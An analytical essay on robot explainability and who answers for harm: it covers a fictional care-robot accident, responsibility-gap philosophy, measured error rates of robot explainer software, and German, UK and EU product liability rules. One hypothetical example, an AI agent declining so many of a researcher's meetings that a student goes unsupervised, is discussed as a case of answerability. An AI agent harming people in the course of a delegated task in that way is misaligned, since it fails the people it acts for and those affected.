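# Can robots explain their choices well enough to hold manufacturers, owners and users to account?

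## What does it mean for a robot to explain a choice, and who might answer for it?

A robot's explanation is an account, understandable to people, of how particular inputs led the robot to a particular action. Engineers want such accounts for finding faults, and manufacturers hope they will win users' trust. Courts, insurers, accident investigators and injured people want them to help work out who should answer for harm a robot causes. Manufacturers design and sell the robot; owners keep, maintain and deploy it; and users direct or supervise it at the time. One person or company may fill two of these roles. The robots discussed here are physical machines, from home helpers to self-driving cars.

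### The robot that raised no alarm

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues work through a fictional case in *Robot Accident Investigation*. Rose, an elderly woman, lives in a retirement complex with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and calls for help if she falls or stops moving. She climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard, slips and falls to the kitchen floor. The robot does not call for help, and a neighbour finds her some time later. The paramedic notices the robot wandering between the living area and the kitchen with no apparent aim. Rose recovers, and her family want to know what went wrong.

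The imagined investigators interview everyone involved and read the robot's data recorder, which stores its inputs, internal states and actions. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and that it failed to raise the alarm for several reasons. A cleaner wiped it down with disinfectant every week, as the complex required, and this had almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, and after the fall she was too weak to call out to a robot more than two metres away. The robot's wireless link to the hub that gathers data from sensors around the flat kept dropping out, including at the time of the fall. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection several times, but Rose most likely did not understand the problem.

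Winfield and colleagues assign no blame, because accident investigators work to prevent the next accident and usually avoid questions of liability. Still, their findings are easy to group by party. The manufacturer might have to answer for a design that sent every alarm through one link, for sending a technical fault report to a frail user instead of an engineer, and for testing that missed both problems. The retirement complex, if it owned the robot, might have to answer for the disinfectant and perhaps for the upkeep of the wireless network. Rose forgot the bracelet and did not act on the spoken warnings.

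That list changes once we ask what would have happened otherwise. With undamaged sensors the robot might have detected the fall, but it still could not have raised the alarm without the hub. The bracelet also worked through the hub, so wearing it would not have helped. The most natural complaints against the owner and the user therefore concern things that did not affect whether the alarm was raised. No alarm was raised because the connection was lost and the design provided no backup. Nobody could have learned this from watching the robot wander about. Five of the investigators' six recommendations change the design of the robot or the hub, and the sixth is to stop the cleaner using disinfectant. These recommendations are not findings of fault, though, and a court would want facts that the scenario leaves out, such as whether the manual warned against disinfectant.

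### Responsibility, accountability, liability, answerability

People blur these four words together in everyday speech, but responsibility is the broadest. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of the word: being a cause of an event, having a duty that comes with a role, being open to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. The cleaner was a cause of the damage to the sensors, but she was probably not morally responsible for it, since moral responsibility on the paper's account requires that a person could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. When people argue over how to divide responsibility for a harm, they mean responsibility in a fairly demanding sense. They are asking which person or body the harm can fairly be attributed to, morally or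 legally.

The robot itself cannot be held responsible for its choices. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. They do not count it as a moral agent either, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Some philosophers fear that this leaves a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no human meets the usual conditions for being responsible.

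Liability is narrower than that: it is a legal duty to compensate for a harm, or exposure to punishment for it. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, the injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The retirement complex could have been careless with the disinfectant and still not be liable for the time Rose spent on the floor, because the carelessness did not keep her there. Strict liability, by contrast, can make a party pay without proof of fault.

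Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, describe accountability as a relation between an agent, who must justify its conduct, and a forum, which can question the agent and pass judgement. The agent bears the consequences if its account fails. Rose's family hardly have such a forum. Winfield and colleagues doubt that the English regulators of care and of workplace safety have the expertise to investigate a robot accident, which leaves the family relying on the manufacturer's goodwill. A manufacturer could then be responsible for a harm without, in practice, having to account for it to anyone.

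Answerability comes before blame. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosopher R. A. Duff imagines that you come home to find your car badly damaged, and a neighbour admits driving into it. Before blaming him, you would expect him to explain, and you could criticise him if he shrugged and walked off. He might offer a justification (he swerved to avoid a child) or an excuse (he looked after his car, and the steering failed without warning). Either would avert blame while conceding that he was the right person to ask. If he has no good answer, he becomes liable to blame.

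Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, extends this to people who did nothing wrong. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type, even if she took every reasonable precaution. In his example, a self-driving vehicle crashes in fog. The vehicle sped up because the engineer's software mistook a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions, and the owner had fitted tyres with poor grip on wet roads. Neither the software error nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds both the engineer and the owner answerable, though most moral philosophers would require some fault. If he is right, the maker of Rose's robot owes her family an answer however thoroughly it tested the machine.

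In Kiener's sense, a person answers for an action by giving the reasons she saw for it, and sometimes she need only say that she did her best and failed. He explicitly distinguishes answerability from explainability. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) instead expect the car to give an account of what it did so that people can assign responsibility. The two positions are compatible if we treat the car's account as evidence. The manufacturer then answers for what the car did, and the machine's record or explanation may support or undermine that answer.

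### What an explanation is not

Transparency is openness about how a system works in general. Williams, Cloete and colleagues, in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, compare many official definitions and find a common core: relevant information about the system, such as its code and its use of data, is readily available. If the maker of Rose's robot had published every line of its software, her family, or an expert they hired, could have learned from the code that fall detection depended on the hub, but not that the hub dropped out that afternoon.

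A justification goes further than an explanation. Once the family know why no call went out, they can still ask whether it was acceptable to build the robot that way, and more detail about the causes won't settle that. In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) want robots to supply causes, purposes and justifications together. One of their examples is a real patrol robot near Los Angeles, meant to discourage littering on a public boardwalk. When a fight broke out, a distressed bystander pushed the robot's buttons to reach the police, but no call went through and the robot continued its patrol. Such a robot could truthfully explain that its job was to deal with litter and that only an authorised official could redirect it. The people who built and deployed it would still have to justify using a machine with buttons that a frightened person would take for a way to call the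 police.

### Logs, reconstructions and the robot's own words

People use the word "explanation" for at least four things that a robot accident can produce, and these vary greatly as evidence.

The rawest material for an explanation is a log. In Rose's case, the log covered the previous 24 hours, with timestamped entries of positions, actions and samples of the robot's other inputs and outputs. It included the dropped connections and some erroneous camera data, but had no entry for the fall. Few relatives could work out from those entries that the robot had no means of calling for help.

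An expert can reconstruct what happened from the log and other evidence. Winfield and colleagues propose using why-because analysis. Investigators list the facts, including things that should have happened but did not, choose the mishap to explain, and work back through its causes. They test each link with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had some fact been different. In Rose's case, much of what they needed was not in the log, and they learned about the disinfectant from the cleaner.

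Separate software can also explain a choice after the event, which is called a post-hoc explanation. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) fitted a home-assistance robot with one explainer program for each of five parts of its software, plus a selector that chooses which explainer should answer each question. They staged 20 kinds of failure or puzzling behaviour, so that they knew the true cause each time, and collected 180 explanations from each of three systems. HEXAR named the true cause in 97% of cases and included something false in 7%. A single language model that read all the logs named the true cause in 73% and included something false in 28%. All three systems used a language model small enough to run on a home graphics card, and a stronger one might well do better.

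The remaining system ran all five explainers and merged their output. It found the true cause in 92% of cases and added something false in 32%. In one test the robot was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. The merged explanation reported this correctly but also said, falsely, that the robot's plan was wrong. In a lawsuit, that error could shift blame from whoever left the robot plugged in to the manufacturer.

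Finally, a robot can give its own spoken or written account, produced by the same system that chose the action. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) studies robots whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. To explain a surprising action, the program looks up the intention behind it and the circumstances that affected the decision. Users who considered kitchen-cleaning scenarios preferred short explanations containing exactly that information. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) reviews robots that use an internal model of cause and effect, and whose explanations can also cover actions they could have taken but did not. A listener cannot tell from the wording which kind of explanation she is getting, because the explainer software of Love and colleagues also uses "I", even though it had no part in choosing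 the action.

### Modules or a single learned policy

How well a robot's choices can be explained depends on how engineers built its control software. In a modular self-driving car, perception software turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Localisation software places the car on a map. Prediction software estimates where each object will be a few seconds later. A planner picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts these into steering, acceleration and braking. Each stage passes the next a message that an engineer can read, so after a collision an investigator can check whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian, detected her but predicted her path wrongly, or predicted it correctly but planned badly.

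The alternative is a single learned policy, which maps what the robot senses to what it does. Developers train this policy instead of writing it as rules. A neural network takes in camera images as arrays of numbers and turns them into movement commands through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights used in that arithmetic over many examples until the output is close to the behaviour the developers want. A recorder can store every number the network computes, but no engineer gave those numbers a meaning, and there may be no single place in the network that represents "pedestrian" or "person on the floor". Some learned policies, known as vision-language-action models, take in text as well as images and can write out reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they move.

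A modular car's pedestrian detector is usually a trained network itself, so the messages between modules can show which part failed but not why. Knowing which part failed often still helps a lot in dividing blame. For example, an investigator who knows that the detector missed someone can check the stored image to see whether the owner had let the lens get dirty.

When a robot runs on a single learned policy, there may be little to check its explanations against, and the main worry becomes their faithfulness, which is how closely they reflect the process that produced the action. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. If a robot with broken sensors reports that it did not call for help because it found nobody on the floor, its explanation may be faithful even though its description of the room is false. Software can also give an unfaithful explanation by citing a true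 fact that played no part in the action.

Arnold and colleagues give the example of a robot that drops something. It may have fumbled, or it may have let go because it wrongly registered an instruction from the user. A fumble points to the gripper, and so to the manufacturer or whoever maintained it, whereas a wrongly registered instruction points to the speech software and perhaps the user's own words. An explanation that sounds reasonable but misstates the cause could put the blame on the wrong party, which is why they reject after-the-fact rationalisations of black-box systems for robots that work among people.

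This discussion raises three claims about robots and blame, any of which could be false while the others hold. The first is that nobody can fairly divide the blame before knowing why the robot acted as it did. Rose's case lends this some support, because the obvious suspects changed once the investigators had traced the causes, but the explanation came from the investigators and not from the robot. The second is that lawyers and engineers can specify what a legally sufficient explanation must contain for a court to decide. The third and most sweeping is that learned systems cannot give reasons at all, and that whatever a trained network writes about its own action is a story unconnected to what produced the action. If the third claim is true, and fair blame requires the machine's own reasons, then a robot that runs on a single learned policy could injure someone and leave no fair way to decide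 who should answer for it.

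## Why would assigning responsibility require an explanation from the machine?

The worry that nobody could fairly answer for such a robot rests on an old idea about people. Aristotle held that we are responsible for an action only if it originates in us and we are not ignorant of what we are doing. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, takes these as his starting point, and philosophers call them the control condition and the knowledge (or epistemic) condition. Add a claim about learning machines, and we get an argument that fair blame depends on explanation:

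1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and knew, or could have known, what she was doing.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that nobody who made, owned or used it controlled or could have foreseen.
3. An explanation from the machine would supply the missing knowledge, and nothing else would.
4. So without such an explanation, it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for what the machine did.

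Matthias made the classic case for the first two premises in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Baum, Mantel and colleagues defend something close to the third, for people who act on a machine's advice, in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But the argument is flawed as it stands, because it makes responsibility depend on control as well as knowledge, and an explanation supplies only knowledge. If nobody controlled the robot, explaining its behaviour won't make anyone responsible for it. A defender can fix this only for cases where knowing more gives someone more control, as it does for a person who is still deciding whether to follow the machine's advice.

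### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what happens if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. The operating manual sets the boundary between the two by describing what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down his house with a candle, we blame him, but if the candle explodes, we blame the maker.

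Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the loss.

For Matthias, the difficulty starts when the vehicle learns. It now stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these memories to choose its route. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and the code correct, and that the vehicle chose its route using data it had gathered after landing. Matthias makes the same point with AIBO, Sony's robot dog. He imagines an advanced version that adjusts its walk to save battery power and discovers that galloping helps. It then runs into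 a small child, though nobody programmed it to gallop and the parents had only switched it on.

These examples reflect programmers' gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every line can explain the program, and any error in it is hers. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, she no longer dictates the order of the steps, but she can still read and correct the rules. A neural network has no rules to read, so she can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If it goes on learning by trial and error while in use, her tests go out of date, and she has to let it make mistakes because that is how it improves. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the code. A machine that moves around may do all this out of her sight. By then, Matthias calls her a "creator of software organisms", and much of her former control has passed to the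 surroundings in which the machine learns.

Matthias thinks a human supervisor could not take back control of a machine that has information she lacks or works too fast for her to follow. He also does not expect people to give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same jobs. He concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control. Moral practice and the law must therefore find some way to deal with the resulting gap in responsibility, he argues, but he does not propose that the machine explain itself.

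The argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. If developers train a policy and then freeze it, the manufacturer can at least test what it sells, though no set of tests will cover every situation. A bigger weakness is that Matthias asks who controlled the *specific* behaviour. In another of his cases, a lift that learns traffic patterns strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he finds the manufacturer not responsible. But he concedes a lot by granting in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. The maker of the robot dog could have foreseen that a machine free to change its own gait might hit a child, even without foreseeing galloping, and it could have capped the speed. If it didn't, it is responsible for leaving the speed uncapped, because that was under its control.

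That leaves the cases where everyone took reasonable precautions and the machine did harm anyway. Baum, Mantel and colleagues expect many such cases. A thoroughly tested system can still fail when features of a situation combine in an unusual way, and even the best system anyone could have built may make rare mistakes. They don't estimate how often this happens, and neither does Matthias.

### The human who needs the machine's reasons

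To fill the gap, Baum, Mantel and colleagues would often put a human in the loop, so that the machine recommends and a person decides. In their main example, which does not involve a robot, a personnel manager named Herbert uses accredited software to help him choose between job applicants. Because the software is biased, it recommends rejecting April, a Black woman. Herbert has good grounds to trust the software and follows its advice. On their account, he is responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her, because he was in no position to know that he was doing so. They compare him to someone who turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour.

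Baum, Mantel and colleagues then consider a harder case, in which Herbert had put April in his top three before he saw the software's list, and she isn't on it. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her particular mix of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he does will be arbitrary. They argue that this creates a dilemma for anyone who wants human oversight without explanation. If the human and the software agree, the advice was pointless. If they disagree, and the human's own grounds are less than conclusive, he no longer knows whether he is correcting a mistake or making one. They allow that a good track record, either the human's or the software's, might sometimes settle which to trust.

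What Herbert needs, they argue, is the software's reasons: which facts it counted for and against April, how heavily, and which facts cancelled others out. A counterfactual would serve him less well. Imagine the software reports that it would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. Herbert still can't tell whether it treated the bribe as evidence of bad character or merely as cancelling the credit for the degree, and he might accept one of these and reject the other. (By a "reason" they mean information that played a certain role in producing the output, which is a thinner notion than the everyday one.)

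In this setting the precondition argument works fairly well. The explanation reaches Herbert while he can still act on it, so he gains control along with knowledge. A driverless car that brakes too late gives nobody that chance. The authors admit that an emergency may leave too little time to hand control to a human, let alone to explain the situation first. If driverless cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, they think it may be permissible to leave the resulting responsibility gaps open, though they refuse to say the same of autonomous weapons. So their argument does not carry over to a robot acting alone, because an explanation given after a crash comes too late to give a bystander an informed choice.

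Part of it does carry over, however, because people make decisions about robots before and between the robots' actions. Suppose that a month before Rose's fall, the same model of robot had failed to report a fall in another flat, and an engineer had traced the failure to the wireless link. The manufacturer would then have known about the risk, and so would the retirement complex if someone had passed the finding on. Leaving Rose's robot as it was would have been an informed choice, so an explanation of one accident can make people responsible for the next. They could not have protected themselves by declining to investigate, either. Baum, Mantel and colleagues accept the common view that a person can be indirectly responsible, through her own ignorance, if she failed in a duty to stay informed.

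### An explanation owed to the injured

Coeckelbergh agrees that people who use a machine they don't understand fail the knowledge condition. Aristotle's list of things a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument he is using, and Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers have neglected that item. He adds a second reason to want explanations. We are responsible *to* people as well as *for* things, and those affected by an action may rightly ask why it happened. He mentions the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated system kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The manufacturer and the airline, he writes, could not very well explain to the families of the dead what had happened.

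In Coeckelbergh's view, humans do the explaining. Information from the machine matters only because it helps a developer or owner answer for the machine's choices, so the machine need only be transparent enough for that. He sees no need to demand a complete causal history, since nobody expects one from people explaining their own actions. He suggests asking the people who may be affected what sort of explanation they want.

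Coeckelbergh's two grounds for explanation conflict when nobody understands the machine. Under the knowledge condition, a maker that cannot explain its robot did not know what it was doing, which tends to excuse the maker. Under the relational account, the same maker owes an explanation and has failed to provide one. He does not settle which ground should prevail, but he calls relying on an unexplained system morally problematic overreliance at the least, and perhaps a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility. When a company chose to sell or deploy the robot, that seems a better view than excusing the maker, because otherwise a manufacturer could escape responsibility by building machines that nobody can understand.

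### Nobody responsible, or nobody identified?

Baum, Mantel and colleagues separate two questions about harms to which many people contributed: whether anyone is responsible, and whether we can find out who. Two imaginary crashes show the difference. In one, the engineers, the owner and the passenger all took every reasonable care, but an unpredictable coincidence caused the car to hit a pedestrian. In the other, the owner ignored a warning to replace a failing sensor, and a fire then destroyed the car's records. A full explanation would expose the owner in the second case, but in the first it would only confirm that nobody was to blame.

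The precondition argument confuses what the engineer or owner knew, or didn't know, when she acted with what the people judging her learn from an explanation after the accident. The explanation can't change what she knew, though it may reveal what she knew or what a simple test would have told her. So for a robot acting alone, the argument can establish at most that without an explanation we may not be entitled to say who is responsible. It can't establish that nobody is responsible. The weaker conclusion still matters, because blaming someone on a guess is unfair even when the guess is right.

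It can be hard to find out who is responsible when a machine causes harm. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, those who might be responsible included, on Coeckelbergh's list, the software's developers, the carmaker, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state regulator. Code may pass between organisations for years before it reaches a vehicle, and what looks like a failure of the AI may come from a sensor or from the connection between two parts that each work properly. Coeckelbergh adds that the parties may have an interest in misrepresenting what they contributed. That is a good reason to seek independent evidence and not to rely too heavily on explanations from the manufacturer's own software.

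The explanation also doesn't always have to come from the machine. In Rose's case, the investigators learned about the disinfectant from the cleaner. Even Matthias, who calls neural networks black boxes, accepts that people can learn how one behaves by feeding it test inputs, provided that it has stopped changing. A fair judgement requires enough knowledge about the machine, and the robot's own account is one possible source. It could be the only adequate source for particular accidents, where the logs contain little information and nobody can recreate the conditions.

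### Robbins: explain decisions, not machines

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks the demand for explanation should apply to decisions that could do harm, whoever or whatever makes them, rather than to AI in general. He wants an explanation when his daughter hits her brother but accepts "I don't know" when she breaks into a dance, and it would be odd to conclude that children in general must be explicable. Robbins would not let machine learning make potentially harmful decisions at all, but he has no objection to opaque software for other tasks. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, with 93% accuracy against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He argues that if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without the software.

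This is harder to apply to robots than to loans or prison sentences. A home robot makes thousands of small movements a day, almost all of them harmless, and nobody can tell in advance which one will knock someone over. Robbins himself says that it would be incredibly difficult to establish that an algorithm carries no risk of harm. A missed alarm also stops being harmless once people depend on the system. He acknowledges in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software flags one. Similarly, Rose's family might have phoned more often without the robot.

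The "catch" in Robbins's title is a separate argument. To judge whether a machine's reasons were good, a person must already know which considerations are acceptable, and Robbins says that person could then write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. This has some force for loans, but it fails for driving. Any driver knows that a pedestrian in the road is a reason to brake, but nobody can write rules for finding pedestrians in camera images that work as well as a trained network. An accident investigator also often doesn't need to judge the machine's reasons, and may just want to know whether the lens was dirty.

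Robbins is more convincing about what triggers the duty to explain. If a robot injures someone, there is a duty to explain why, whether the robot ran on a neural network or a few hand-written rules, and that duty can fall on the people who deployed the robot.

### Answering without control or fault

In a paper published in September 2024, Kiener denies that there is a gap. His condition for answerability deliberately requires neither control over the outcome nor foresight of it. He supports it with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver dismissed this as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, most of us would find him callous. Kiener thinks the driver owes it to the parents to acknowledge his part, tell them how it happened and assure them that he took care. The argument draws on the legal philosopher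 John Gardner, who held that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had reason not to hit anyone. Because he hit someone anyway, part of the next best thing is to answer for it. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability because it requires no fault, and he presents it as the best account of such cases, not as a proof.

With a self-driving vehicle, many people fit the description: software engineers, testers, interface designers, safety consultants, regulators, the owner. Each is fully answerable, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others also contributed. Kiener therefore finds an abundance of responsibility where Matthias found a gap, but he admits that abundance is also a problem. Society cannot call everyone to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that suitable people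 could volunteer to take responsibility, so that nobody else has to make that arbitrary choice. But a manufacturer facing a lawsuit has a strong incentive not to volunteer.

Critics will say that answerability does not restore the blame that had gone missing. Baum, Mantel and colleagues had already argued that if nobody is to blame for April's rejection, she is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster, which seems wrong when so many people built and used the system that harmed her. They also expect people to be more careful if they can be blamed. Kiener replies that once there is a fair practice of making people answer, it is unclear what blame would add, and that blame can still follow when the answers reveal a fault. The case for blame is more convincing where discrimination is concerned, but Kiener's reply is stronger for accidents in which everyone took care, since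 we already live with road accidents that are nobody's fault.

The philosopher David Shoemaker raises a different objection. He holds that people can answer only for what reflects their judgement, and that someone who could not have foreseen a harm had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that this person had an earlier opportunity to respond, by taking precautions against harms of that type. Their paper is about software agents, not robots, and because Kiener co-wrote it, it extends his view without independently supporting it.

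The paper is useful here mainly because it separates answerability from blame. In its example, a researcher lets an AI agent manage her correspondence, and the agent turns down so many meetings that one of her students ends up without supervision. She owes the student an answer. Like the neighbour in Duff's example, she can avert blame with a justification or an excuse. She might also show that the harm fell outside her role, or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these applies, she can apologise, though she is then open to blame. She still owes the student an answer even if she cannot reconstruct what the agent took into account. If this holds for robots as well, a manufacturer cannot avoid answering by pointing out that its neural network is opaque. It can still say what it tested, what it warned of, and why it released a machine whose choices it could not explain.

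Even strict answerability requires facts about the machine. In one of Kiener's variations, a glitch in the settings chosen by the vehicle's user makes it speed up. Otherwise, a malfunction in an engineer's backup system would have made it speed up anyway. Kiener holds only the user answerable for the harm, because the engineer's backup never came into play. A witness at the roadside could not tell the two possibilities apart, so someone has to establish which piece of software acted. A decent log might be enough for that, without an account of the machine's reasons. Blaming the user would require more, including evidence of what he could have known about his settings. Who should pay is a separate question. Baum, Mantel and colleagues point out that the law could make a car's registered keeper strictly liable even where nobody is morally responsible for the crash.

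## When can the law assign liability without an explanation?

German law already makes a vehicle's keeper liable without requiring an explanation of the vehicle's behaviour. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense and decides how to use it, usually the registered owner. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must pay compensation if the vehicle, while in operation, kills or injures someone or damages property. The main exceptions are use of the vehicle without the keeper's permission and force majeure, which covers a landslide but not a software error. If an automated driving function caused the accident, the cap on compensation for deaths and injuries rises from €5 million to €10 million. Insurance is compulsory, so an insurer normally pays.

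A pedestrian hit by a driverless car in Berlin can therefore collect compensation even if nobody finds out why the car failed to stop. This is a serious problem for the precondition argument, which concluded that it is unjust to hold anyone responsible without an explanation from the machine. Its defenders can reply, correctly, that the keeper is merely liable, and that liability without fault carries no blame. But this concedes that victims can be compensated without an explanation, and compensation is much of what people want from assigning responsibility. Making the keeper pay also does not seem unjust, since he chose to put a heavy, fast machine on a public road for his own benefit and could insure against the risk.

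Britain treats compensation and punishment separately. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle authorised as self-driving must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and is not criminally liable for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right or withdraw the authorisation. The user-in-charge must still take over when the car gives proper notice, and remains liable for matters such as insuring the car. In June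 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

A British court deciding whether the person in the seat committed a driving offence would mostly need to know whether the self-driving feature was on and whether the time for taking over had run out. A timestamped record can establish both without explaining why the car acted as it did. The regulator would still want to know why the car ran the light before deciding what the company must change.

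### Defective products in the EU

Neither country has a rule like this for a robot in someone's flat, so the injured person's best claim is usually against the manufacturer. Under an EU directive of 1985, manufacturers are liable for damage caused by defective products whether or not they were careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces it and expressly counts software as a product. The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Robots sold earlier stay under the old rules, although a major software update could make one legally a new product and so bring it under the new rules.

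A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals (the directive's explanatory preamble) in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. On that view, the maker of Matthias's galloping robot dog would have to pay, because it sold a machine that could behave unexpectedly.

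The Directive still leaves manufacturers a defence that fits some learned behaviour. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This standard is demanding because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not just on what the company knew. A manufacturer could hardly meet it by showing that its own tests missed the galloping if a longer trial would have revealed it.

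### From disclosure to presumption

By default, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. If the robot runs a learned policy, she may have no idea how to prove the defect or its link to the damage, so the European Parliament and Council gave her several forms of help.

If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer cannot refuse simply because the material contains trade secrets, though the court can keep them confidential. Judges can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. According to the recitals, this can mean creating new documents by compiling or classifying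 what the manufacturer already holds. For a robot, that might be a readable timeline drawn from thousands of log entries. This is the closest the Directive comes to requiring an explanation, which must come from the manufacturer rather than the robot.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose what it is required to disclose. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Council of the European Union takes this to include a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. The same presumption applies if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use, such as a glass bottle that explodes.

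The presumption of causation is separate. Once it is established that the product is defective, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that sort of defect. So a manufacturer that withholds its records does not automatically lose. If the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner withholds the log from a claimant whose ceiling collapsed, this presumption is unlikely to help her, because vacuum cleaner defects don't typically cause ceilings to collapse.

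The last form of help matters most for robots that learn. A manufacturer may disclose everything it has without helping the claimant, because the material is an enormous file of numbers. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume what she cannot prove, as long as she shows that it is likely. The recitals list machine learning as one source of such difficulty. She does not have to explain the AI system or show why it is hard to explain.

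The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, but a missing explanation counts against it. If a robot arm swings into a visitor's face and the court presumes a defect, the manufacturer may well win by showing that the visitor had reached past a guard and pulled the arm. It can't rebut the presumption just by saying that nobody can explain the network's outputs, so an opaque network gives it little protection against having to pay compensation.

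Still, the claimant needs some evidence of her own. If a robot carrying a tray bumps into a resident who has just stepped backwards, the collision alone does not make a defect likely, since a robot without one might have hit her too. A court would want to know when the robot detected her and how quickly it could have stopped. Grozdanovski (2024), in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, goes further and treats explainable AI as necessary for causal explanations of harm. He describes the EU's approach to AI liability as a "refuge of ignorance". That is a fair complaint if the aim of a lawsuit is to find out what happened. A presumption lets a court decide who pays while the cause remains unknown, and some of those decisions will be wrong. But without a presumption, the injured person usually bears the loss, even though the cause is still unknown.

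### Where the new rules apply

A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law, and all 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to do so. Less than four months before the deadline, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since finished too, and its Act applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's consultation closed on 12 November, but on 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, could find no government bill on the parliament's website.

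The delay matters because a person cannot normally sue a private company on the basis of a directive that her country has not enacted. National courts must interpret their existing law to fit the directive where possible, but they can't invent a presumption that contradicts that law. Some national differences will remain even after every country has enacted the Directive. Reed Smith note that Finland will still refuse manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a looser version of the "excessive difficulties" test, which would make the presumptions easier to obtain, but it is unclear whether the Directive permits that.

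The Directive covers manufacturers, importers and certain others in the supply chain. It does not cover an owner who maintains a robot badly or a user who gives it a reckless instruction, unless they have modified it so heavily that they count as its manufacturer. Otherwise, claims against owners and users depend on national law and usually require proof of fault. In September 2022 the European Commission tried to make such claims easier with its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the AI Liability Directive. According to the text on EU Monitor, it was aimed mainly at fault-based claims, for any type of victim and any type of damage. According to EUbusiness, it proposed two main measures: access for victims to evidence about high-risk AI, and a presumption of causality, so that victims need not explain in detail how a fault had led to the damage.

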